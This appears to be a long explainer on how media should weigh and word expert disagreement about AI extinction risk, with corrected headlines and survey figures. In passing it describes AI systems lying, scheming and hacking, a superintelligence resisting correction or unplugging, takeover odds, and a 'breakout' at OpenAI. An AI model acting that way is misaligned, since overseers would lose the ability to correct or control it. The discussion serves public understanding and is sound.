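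Thomas's defence works better for AI than for climate change. Jones complained about guests who got established facts wrong, and there are no established facts about the size of the risk from future AI. Much of the dispute concerns how people and institutions will behave, so an economist or a security analyst may be a better critic of Hubinger than another machine-learning researcher. But the failed debates show that producers need to decide beforehand whether a discussion is about the danger or about what to do about it, choose guests for that question, and stop them when they drift from it.

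### Wikipedia's three sizes of view

Wikipedia asks its editors to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. The policy includes a rough test from a 2003 message by co-founder Jimmy Wales.

| Who holds the view | How an editor can tell | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Commonly accepted reference works support it | Most of the space |
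| Significant minority | It is easy to name prominent supporters | Less space, with its minority status clear |
| Tiny minority | Neither of these | Left out, except perhaps from an article about the view itself |

The last row applies even if the view is true and the editor can prove it, because an encyclopedia is supposed to contain only knowledge that has already been published.

Hubinger's estimate belongs in the middle row, since Hinton is a prominent supporter of a similar one. There is no clear majority view to put in the top row, because no commonly accepted reference work gives a probability of extinction by AI. When reputable sources conflict and are about equally prominent, Wikipedia asks editors to describe both sides and look for a disinterested account of the disagreement. Editors may write "most people think" only if a published survey supports it.

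A view can also be prominent in sources without having much support among experts. Newspapers covered the September warnings heavily for weeks, which made the severe view more prominent without adding much evidence for it. Wikipedia guards against this by preferring the most authoritative sources and warning editors not to give recent news too much weight, but both precautions depend on the editor's judgement.

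Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, objects to proportional weight altogether. His January 2002 draft of the policy required articles to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without implying that any side was correct. The two versions would lead to similar articles on the size of the future risk, but they differ more on whether today's chatbots could take control of humanity. An article that followed proportional weight would make it obvious that experts reject the idea, while Sanger's draft would bar an editor from hinting that the experts are right.

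Presenting two sides doesn't ensure that they address each other. In 2023 Improve the News' *Tech CEOs, AI Experts Warn of Existential Risk* followed its news with two narratives of similar length. "Narrative A" was that people may become unable to control sophisticated AI, and "Narrative B" was that AI could help with inequality and climate change and must stay on its current track. Both could be true, so the second didn't help readers judge whether the first was wrong. Wikipedia discourages this kind of layout and asks editors to work the debate into the main text.

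### Advice written for AI stories

CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) describes news organisations as having to set their own rules for AI, and is mainly about journalists who use it. Advice on reporting on AI comes mostly from panels, trainers and critics.

At a conference described in Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), investigative reporter Niamh McIntyre criticised the jargon and mystification that put non-specialist journalists off the subject. According to *The AI stories we tell*, Akshat Rathi, a Bloomberg climate reporter who spoke on the same panel, has pointed out that climate science took decades to build a consensus and that AI is moving much faster. That difference is a good reason to be careful with rules borrowed from climate coverage.

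A training card in the Journalism AI Library goes much further, quoting the freelance trainer Olaya Argüeso Pérez: "Avoid describing AI to your audience as an existential threat." She wants journalists to focus on potential harms in the present. Her advice is sensible if it means that reporters shouldn't state the threat as a fact. But as a rule about what to cover, it settles the dispute in advance, and a BBC journalist who followed it would leave out a significant strand of thought. It may also rest on the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm, but Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of that in their experiments.

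The Freethink opinion article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says reporters should ask who is giving any warning of out-of-control AI, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for their work. The article traces much of the funding to a few wealthy donors linked to effective altruism and to "rationality", an overlapping movement that grew up around online forums. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Readers should know about this donation when the group lobbies for regulation.

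The article is weaker on the warnings themselves. It calls one group of scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying them, and it doesn't address who pays the optimists, whom it describes as the people who build things. A reporter can ask everyone in the story, including Jensen Huang, the same three questions.

### How the International AI Safety Report words a split

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control for governments around the world, although its contributors disagree about it. The report states, "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." It adds that some experts consider such scenarios "implausible", while others think them likely enough to "merit attention" because the harm could be so severe.

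Without adopting either view, the report traces the disagreement to three questions: what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use their abilities against people, and where people will deploy them. It then reviews the evidence on each question and takes a position where the evidence is good enough. For example, it finds that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require.

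This wording is fair but omits how many experts hold each view. "Some" and "others" could each mean 5% of experts or 95%. The report cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible, but those counts don't show how common either view is among experts. The two positions are also not quite opposites, since superforecasters mostly thought the risk was very small but still wanted more resources devoted to it.

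The executive summary's paragraph on loss of control also omits the split among experts. It explains the term, reassures readers about current systems and lists some worrying trends. The paragraph on jobs, a few lines later, does mention that economists disagree. A reporter who reads only the summary could easily think loss of control is less disputed than the effect on jobs.

The list of contributors can mislead too. Hinton, Narayanan and Dietterich are senior advisers, and Kapoor was one of the writers. According to a disclaimer, the report need not reflect the views of any of them, or even of Bengio, its chair. "More than 100 experts warn of AI extinction" would therefore misreport it. The report also draws only on evidence published before December 2025, so its description of current systems predates the July breakout at OpenAI.

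### Dissent on the record

American intelligence agencies have a more exact way to report disagreement. A National Intelligence Estimate gives their joint judgement, and any agency that disagrees can explain why in the text, under its own name.

In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted that he wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but did not think the evidence made a "compelling case" for a comprehensive programme. Much of that evidence consisted of Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes. The bureau agreed with Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium, and thought they were much more likely to be for artillery rockets.

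The classified estimate showed who disagreed, about which claim, and why. A public white paper released the same month stated that "all intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". This was literally defensible, because the bureau agreed about Saddam's ambition, but it concealed the dispute over whether he had restarted a programme. The white paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name their agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the white paper had also dropped many of the estimate's caveats, including phrases such as "we judge".

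Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The bureau was right about that, but it had not dissented from the estimate's claims about chemical and biological weapons, which were also wrong. One success doesn't show that dissenters are usually right. Recording dissent is useful because it lets readers examine the reasons before anyone knows the answer.

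The sentence "All experts agree that AI poses serious risks" would work much as the white paper's sentence did, because it is close to true but hides the disagreement about extinction. Recorded dissent would show that disagreement, but AI research has no fixed membership that votes on a joint text. Hubinger's post would also make a poor dissent because it gives a number with hardly any reasons.

### What opponents can sign together

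In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind "AI 2027". The article lists eleven points of agreement and describes what the five authors still dispute. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, but found none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the five authors revised it until it represented their views.

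Several of the points concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | Agreed | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI would no longer be a "normal technology" if it arrived within a decade | Whether it is likely within a decade |
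| Tests of AI ability | AI will probably soon match human experts on most existing ones | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards would still work on systems far more capable than people |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether improvement would run away or hit obstacles outside the laboratory |

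They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems, that developers should face independent audits, and that whistleblowers should have stronger protections. A reporter can use this agreement to show that the case for audits doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom), since people with such different forecasts all want them.

The article gives no probability of extinction, so it can't show that the two sides are close on that. The five people who took part don't speak for everyone, and neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky was among them. Parts of the agreement have also aged quickly, so joint statements need dates as much as forecasts do. The "AI 2027" side agreed about 2029 "only barely", with median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and a year later Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. All five had expected that AI would still be unable to discover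 new science independently in early 2029, which looks doubtful now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem.

### When an AI product does the explaining

Many people now ask chatbots about AI risk, and developers have written rules for how the chatbots should answer. OpenAI's rule, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, is close to Wikipedia's. OpenAI wants its assistant to present each significant view in its strongest form, but to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence, so that fringe opinions don't appear equal to well-supported ones. In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to share their own opinions on divisive political issues, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

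OpenAI and Anthropic have a conflict of interest when their assistants describe the dangers of products like themselves, and both companies address it in writing. OpenAI forbids its assistant to pursue the company's revenue as a goal in itself. Anthropic wants Claude to consider harm that Claude's behaviour might do to the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs people, and to assess the company as candidly as it would anyone else. These are statements of intent, and only tests can show whether the models follow them.

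It also isn't obvious which way a bias would go. A company that sells AI benefits if customers think AI is safe, but may also benefit if investors think it is immensely powerful. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic describes AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Claude could therefore come to treat the severe view as background knowledge instead of one side of a dispute, even if nobody at Anthropic intended that. The AIRO dashboard's launch forecasts don't fit that pattern neatly, since an Anthropic model gave the lowest probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and an OpenAI model gave the highest.

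Asking several companies' models the same question is an easy check, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. A journalist who quotes a chatbot on AI risk should name its developer, just as they would disclose any other source's stake in the answer.

### One sentence under each rule

Here is how writers following each rule might handle the sentence about a more than 10% chance of extinction. The wording in quotation marks is invented.

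| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Due impartiality (Ofcom, BBC) | Let Hubinger make the claim, challenge it, and include other significant views in the same programme or a linked one |
| Due weight (Wikipedia) | "Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. The median expert on a 2026 forecasting panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050." |
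| Argüeso Pérez's advice | Leave the sentence out and report on present harms |
| International AI Safety Report | "Expert opinion on the likelihood of extinction varies greatly." |
| Recorded dissent | "The panel's median forecast is far lower. Hubinger dissents, for these reasons." |
| Joint statement | "Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment. They disagree about whether AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone within ten years." |
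| AI assistants | Much like the Wikipedia version, with the best argument for each view |

The Safety Report's wording is the safest but gives readers the least information. Wikipedia's wording gives them a sense of scale, but it relies on a panel that answered a different question. Recorded dissent is the only format that requires Hubinger to explain himself.

### Should a grave warning get extra room?

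Giving each view space in proportion to its expert support suits a settled field, where people know roughly how many experts hold each view and the minority has had time to persuade the rest. The size of the risk from AI is not settled in this way, and some people think a warning of extinction deserves more space than the number of experts who support it would give it.

John Mecklin edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the first atomic bomb project founded in 1945. In a remark quoted in CJR's *Q&A* (2023), he said the *Bulletin* covers "the most important things first and most strongly" because other issues can't play out without a civilisation. If one expert in ten predicts that everybody will die, readers will reasonably want more explanation than the single sentence that would be enough for a late train. The evidence is weak too, and a majority that is mostly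 guessing has little claim to crowd out the minority. Rules that allot space in proportion to support are also slow to adapt. A writer who followed them strictly in April 2020 would have given the WHO's denial of airborne spread nearly all the space, and Morawska and Cao a line or two.

But anyone can easily make a prediction more severe, so a rule that gives extra space to the gravest claims rewards whoever describes the worst outcome. It would favour a doomsday sect over a careful economist. Weak evidence is normally a reason to give a claim less space, and any extra space it gets takes the place of other subjects, often harm that is already happening. Even the *Bulletin* doesn't allocate space by severity alone. In 2020 about 40% of its coverage was on nuclear weapons and 40% on climate change, which left roughly a fifth for all disruptive technologies, including AI. Mecklin told CJR in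 2023 that scientists and policy experts differed significantly about whether superintelligence would ever exist.

Much of this dispute comes from treating length as endorsement. Wikipedia allows a long article about a minority view, provided readers can always tell that the view is a minority one and can find out what the majority thinks. If the argument about loss of control has passed the tests for seriousness, a magazine could likewise devote 3,000 words to it and say near the top that most forecasters consider extinction much less likely than Hubinger does. The writer would then explain the warning as thoroughly as its gravity warrants, but with only as much confidence as the evidence supports.

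That compromise needs room. A 40-second radio item has few words for both the explanation and the statement of support, and the qualifications are usually cut first, as Sagan's colleague complained after the oil fires. The case for strict proportion is strongest in items that short.

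## What do common misreports look like, and how can they be corrected?

Most misreports of AI risk occur when a writer shortens an accurate sentence to fit a headline, summary or opening line and leaves out the deadline, condition or definition. In most of the cases below, the same article gives the correct information further down, so an editor could have caught the mistake by reading to the end. Some of these mistakes make experts sound more frightened than they are, and others make them sound calmer.

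### Whose number, and by when

On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade", which means by September 2036. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had given a date (the end of this decade) but no number. Fortune (2026) kept the two statements separate, and TechSpot printed Hubinger's post in full. A headline has room for these distinctions too. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as "the next 10 years", attributes the number to an Anthropic safety researcher, and quotes the departing employee separately.

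Other outlets mixed the two up. The L.A. Times gave the right deadline in its article but the wrong one in the summary above it. The Irish Times combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed both to the "whistleblower". Briefly News' *Shut It Down* correctly attributed the number to Hubinger but described him as a former Anthropic employee, which was true only of Coxon.

| As published | What went wrong | Corrected |
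|---|---|---|
| L.A. Times summary: "more than a 10% chance that advanced AI could wipe out humanity this decade" | The deadline moved from 2036 to about 2030, and one researcher became several | "An Anthropic researcher sees more than a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2036" |
| The Irish Times: a "more than 10 per cent chance of all humans being killed" by the next World Cup | Wrong deadline and wrong speaker | "A more than 10 per cent chance of all humans being killed by 2036, according to a safety researcher at Anthropic" |
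| Briefly News headline: "Former Anthropic Employee Warns AI Has More Than 10% Chance of Killing All Humans" | Hubinger still worked there, and the deadline is missing | "Anthropic Safety Researcher Sees More Than 10% Chance of AI Killing All Humans by 2036" |

Changing the date to 2030 makes the claim stronger. Hubinger did not say that the danger was spread evenly over the ten years, but if it were, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The 2030 version would then more than double the risk by that date. The Irish Times ended its column by putting the odds that humans still exist in 2030 at almost 90%. On the same assumption, they would be about 96%.

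Some people will misread Hubinger's phrase "the next decade" as the 2030s. The introduction to *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) is also ambiguous. It attributes to people in the industry the view that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which might mean by 2030 or by 2036. Giving a calendar year avoids this ambiguity.

Several outlets also wrote of a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone. This wording gives the probability that such an outcome is possible, which almost anybody who accepts the possibility would put at 100%. The corrected versions use "kills" or "wipes out" because the number is only informative as the probability that the outcome happens.

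### A remark that became an estimate

NDTV wrote that Geoffrey Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance" of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. Hinton had only been reacting to Hubinger's number. A person can find 10% reasonable, and 3% and 30% as well, without estimating the chance at any of those numbers. Harford's column included both parts of Hinton's answer in one sentence, saying that hethought the number was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows".

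A corrected version is only a little longer:

> Geoffrey Hinton says a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone is not an unreasonable estimate, though nobody knows how to make a sensible one.

Hinton has given numerical estimates, so a correction that says he never has would also be wrong. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that he has estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and he has said that his independent assessment is above 50%. A reporter who wants Hinton's own figure can use one of these instead of the BBC remark, along with the date he gave it and the fact that he has since denied predicting extinction.

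### Medians and means that became head counts

The technology site Decrypt reported the 2023 survey by AI Impacts as if about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. The 5% was the median probability that respondents gave, not a share of respondents.

The median estimate of extinction risk can differ widely from the share of researchers who see a high risk. If all 100 researchers in a hypothetical group give extinction a 5% chance, the median is 5% and nobody sees a high chance. If five are certain of extinction and the other 95 rule it out, 5% see a high chance and the median is zero. Decrypt described the second situation, and its readers would have concluded that nearly all researchers dismiss the danger. In the real survey, between 38% and 51% gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the question.

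> The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) made the same mistake with a mean, reporting an average probability as a share of experts. Its headline continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The number comes from the MIT and University of Queensland study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts gave an average probability of 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study gives no head count of experts who think AI could develop such capabilities, though 21.6% happened to put them among their three top concerns. The headline also replaced catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities with their development. An expert who gave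 catastrophe a 2% chance presumably thinks that AI could develop them, so the real share is probably far higher than one in five.

A better headline would be "Experts Put Risk of Catastrophe From Dangerous AI Capabilities at About One in Five". It would still need a definition of "catastrophe", which most coverage of this study handled poorly.

### "A million deaths", or $100 billion

In that study, an event is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but would pass the financial threshold, since Carlsmith once put the cost of six Katrinas at about $1 trillion.

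Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill millions". The $100 billion figure appears several paragraphs later. The Korean broadcaster SBS, working from the Axios story, went further. Its headline, *5년 안에 100만 명 사망 확률 20%"…AI 전문가들 '재앙' 경고*, gives a 20% probability of a million deaths within five years, though the article itself includes the full definition.

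Nobody can repair the headline by working out how much of the 21.5% refers to deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, for instance money, because it is easier to quantify, and that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They also describe the numbers as averages of personal beliefs, not frequencies that anyone has checked against events. The headline therefore has to carry the definition, or at least its two hardest parts:

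> AI experts see a 20% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030

Another error is reporting the probability for each kind of risk as the probability for AI overall. The experts gave each of 18 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) summarizes this as "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". That is true but rather weak, because if one kind of risk alone has a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that AI causes one in some way can't be lower than that. NDTV kept the $100 billion figure but dropped "at least", and reported a 10% chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, which is too low on the experts' own figures.

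Another mistake is to combine the 18 risks into one figure. Treating them as independent, at 10% each, gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but a single disaster could belong to several categories. The researchers ruled out a combined figure in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study. Attributing the 10% to "each of 18 risks" rather than to "AI" prevents both this mistake and the opposite one of reading 10% as the total risk.

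### "Kills us all"

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In an interview with TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, he said AI Impacts had found that researchers' median view was a roughly 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it".

Three things changed on the way from the survey to the interview:

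- **The number.** The median was 10% only on the question about losing control of AI, and 5% on the other three.
- **The outcome.** The extinction questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people may all survive.
- **The condition.** No question contained the words "if we keep building it". That was Scher's gloss, and a natural one, though it makes the answer sound like a verdict on a policy.

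Scher may have had newer data in mind, since a December 2024 survey, possibly by the same group, had a median of 10%. Even then, "kills us all" would be too narrow a description of a question that included disempowerment.

A reporter can't rewrite a quotation but can add a correction directly after it: "The survey's median was 5% on most versions of the question, and the outcome included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction." TVW only attributed the figure to Scher. That tells viewers who said it, but a broadcaster can look up a statistic from a published survey.

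### A greatest worry is not an only worry

Intelligibberish, a small website, published the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), but University College London (UCL), which ran the survey, had already described the results in a similar way. Karanam, for the UCL team, asked whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answered that the survey "suggests not".

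*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey question that asked respondents for only one worry: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The same survey shows why the share of respondents who name a risk as their greatest worry shouldn't be reported as the share who worry about it at all. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news when they could choose as many possible negative effects as they liked. Only 8.8% named misinformation as their single greatest worry. A headline that only 9% of AI researchers worry about misinformation would therefore have been wrong by a factor of nearly nine. Nobody knows how large the gap is for extinction, but there's no reason to think the two shares are equal.

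Both headlines need only a small repair:

> Only 3% of AI researchers name the apocalypse as their greatest worry

> Is the existential threat what worries AI researchers most? Our survey suggests not

A writer who wants to show that researchers are fairly relaxed about AI can find a better number in the same paper. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how the risks compare with the benefits, which let every respondent give an overall view. In response, 87% said the benefits outweighed or matched the risks, and 9% said the risks were greater.

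The paper itself contains a small error. It gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that is the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% (4,260 people) were included in the analysis. The 4.3% figure is the one comparable to other surveys' rates of usable answers.

### A coin flip without its condition

In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave two separate estimates. He said that if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could, the result would be "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Later he gave a chance of maybe 20% that within a year misalignment would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage.

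*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes both statements accurately but merges them in its opening, which says a coin toss may be "the best odds we get" for averting a world-ending takeover in the next year or so. Christiano gave coin-flip odds for the fastest and most careless path, so they were close to the worst odds he was describing. He also didn't attach a one-year deadline to them. Wilkins seems to have taken that deadline from the 20% figure.

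> OpenAI Foundation board member Paul Christiano says an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if companies built AI as fast as they could.

Nobody who thinks Christiano is far too pessimistic needs the error. The 20% figure is startling enough, and it is what he said.

### A vote share that became a probability

Researchers can also misreport their own findings. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP, its expert panel. One headline finding was that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prizewinning novels and outcompetes any human software engineer.

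The institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a predicted vote share, not the probability of the scenario. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and readers can't infer the second number from the first.

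The gap can be large. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, the expert still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because the scenarios are open to interpretation. The institute's scoring rewards people for stating the average share they expect:

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 36%

This expert should answer 36%, and the report would then have presented them as giving rapid progress a 36% chance. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23%, the published figure, would have believed that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The 90% and the 20% are invented, so the 4% is not an estimate of what the panel thinks, but it does show how little can be inferred from the 23% about the panel's view of rapid progress.

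Critics on an online forum worked this out over several weeks. They also pointed out that "best match" is weaker than "happens", since a world may resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without containing everything that scenario describes. At least one panellist then admitted answering the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress, and others probably did the same. The answers therefore mix at least two quantities, and no rewording can separate them now.

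The institute's researchers had a reason for the design. They can score a prediction about a future vote, whereas in 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true. They also pointed out, fairly, that this was one question out of 18. By early December 2025 they had changed the wording in the report and in their public summary. A sentence based on the corrected version would be:

> The average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress best matched the "rapid" scenario.

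The corrected finding is much less quotable, which may be why the first version wasn't caught. Articles that repeated the original finding aren't automatically updated when the report changes, so a writer who finds the 23% figure in an old story should check the institute's current text.

### The Yudkowsky and Soares thesis in 150 words

Correcting single sentences is not enough, because a short news item has to get several things right at once. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good test because the book's title already reads like a headline. The account below is 150 words long, not counting its own headline.

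> **Superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, two researchers argue**
>
> Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than people, using anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Few AI researchers are that certain. A 2023 survey asked researchers to assume that machines would outperform people at everything, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that developers can train an AI but can't choose its goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from correcting it. Critics reply that weaker systems would probably go wrong first, giving people time to fix the problem or stop. No safe experiment can settle this in advance. The warning would look weaker if developers could reliably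 detect and correct wrong goals as systems grew more capable, and stronger if they kept failing despite serious effort.

Here are an alarmist and a dismissive version of the same story, with matching parts side by side. Both are invented, but several sentences closely resemble published ones.

| Part | Alarmist version | Dismissive version |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | AI will kill us all, experts warn | The doomsday prophets are back |
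| Claim | Superintelligence will wipe out humanity within the decade. | Two authors think chatbots are about to murder everyone. |
| Who holds it | Leading scientists, including a Nobel laureate, agree. | One of them once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. |
| Reason | AI systems already lie, scheme and hack. | Their case is science fiction. |
| Objection | Companies with billions at stake deny the danger. | Anyone can unplug a machine. |
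| Where experts stand | Researchers put the risk at 10%. | Only 3% of AI researchers worry about the apocalypse. |
| Evidence | Every breakthrough brings the end closer. | Humanity has survived every such prophecy so far. |

### Why the account is written that way

The headline keeps the claim conditional by using "would" where the alarmist one has "will", and "built with today's methods" states the condition. Ordinary speech has room for such a condition, though people sometimes object that it doesn't. Scher included one on television, telling TVW that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". The account gives no deadline because the thesis has none. "Within the decade" in the alarmist version is Coxon's date, again attached to a different claim.

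The corrected version opens with "Two researchers" and their names so that readers don't mistake the view for that of the whole profession. It leaves out Hinton because he finds a 10% risk reasonable, which is far from believing that everyone will die, and citing him would overstate his support for the thesis.

The account gives other experts' position right after the claim, before the argument for it, because editors cut from the bottom. Its number comes from a survey question that told respondents to assume very capable AI, as the thesis does. The general extinction question would have been a poor match because it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe overall, and some respondents may have given a low answer because they doubt that anyone will build such a system. The question used is still an imperfect match, since it did not specify today's methods, and a machine that outperforms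 people at every task may fall well short of a superintelligence. "Few are that certain" rests on the same survey, in which only about one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Including this newer finding would have made the story more current, but placing it next to the thesis would have suggested that half the field accepts the thesis. Somebody who puts the risk at 5% may well want to slow down too.

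The account gives the premise about goals as the reason Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, because the rest of their argument depends on it. "AI systems already lie, scheme and hack" describes real incidents and experiments, and readers would remember it better. But it is evidence for only one step of the argument, some of that evidence comes from simulated settings, and on its own it doesn't explain why they expect extinction rather than just a great deal of fraud.

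The point about early failures is a stronger objection than the familiar "anyone can unplug a machine", which the thesis can answer because a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent that. It is also central to the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, who thought that dangerous systems were quite likely and that people would probably contain them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the mismatch grows as a system gains abilities, so a repair that works on a weak system may not hold on a strong one. A longer account should include that reply, along with the other serious objection, that killing every human would be very hard in practice. Optimists told the L.A. Times that even the strongest AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world.

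The sentence about nanotechnology in the dismissive version is true. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Currier, 2025) excerpts the *Guardian* book review in which it appears. It is fair to mention in a profile of Yudkowsky, or in a story about when superintelligence will arrive, because it affects how far readers should trust his dates. But the thesis gives no date, and even the critical reviewer wrote that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". In a 150-word item, the sentence would have taken the place of the objection, so readers would have learned that one of the book's authors has been wrong before, but not what might be wrong with the argument.

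The last paragraph gives evidence on both sides. It leaves out faster AI progress, which makes the question more urgent but doesn't make the answer more likely to be yes. It also includes the caveat that no safe experiment can settle the question. Some readers will reasonably see this as a weakness of the thesis, and others as the reason to worry.

Plenty is missing. The account does not mention that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, which a story about policy would have to include, and it gives no probability that anyone will build a superintelligence. A radio bulletin would lose still more:

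> Two researchers argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Few AI researchers are that certain, and critics expect warning signs to appear in weaker systems first.

That takes about twelve seconds to read aloud. It leaves out the reasoning, so a listener can't judge the claim, but it keeps the condition, who holds the view, the objection and the state of expert opinion.
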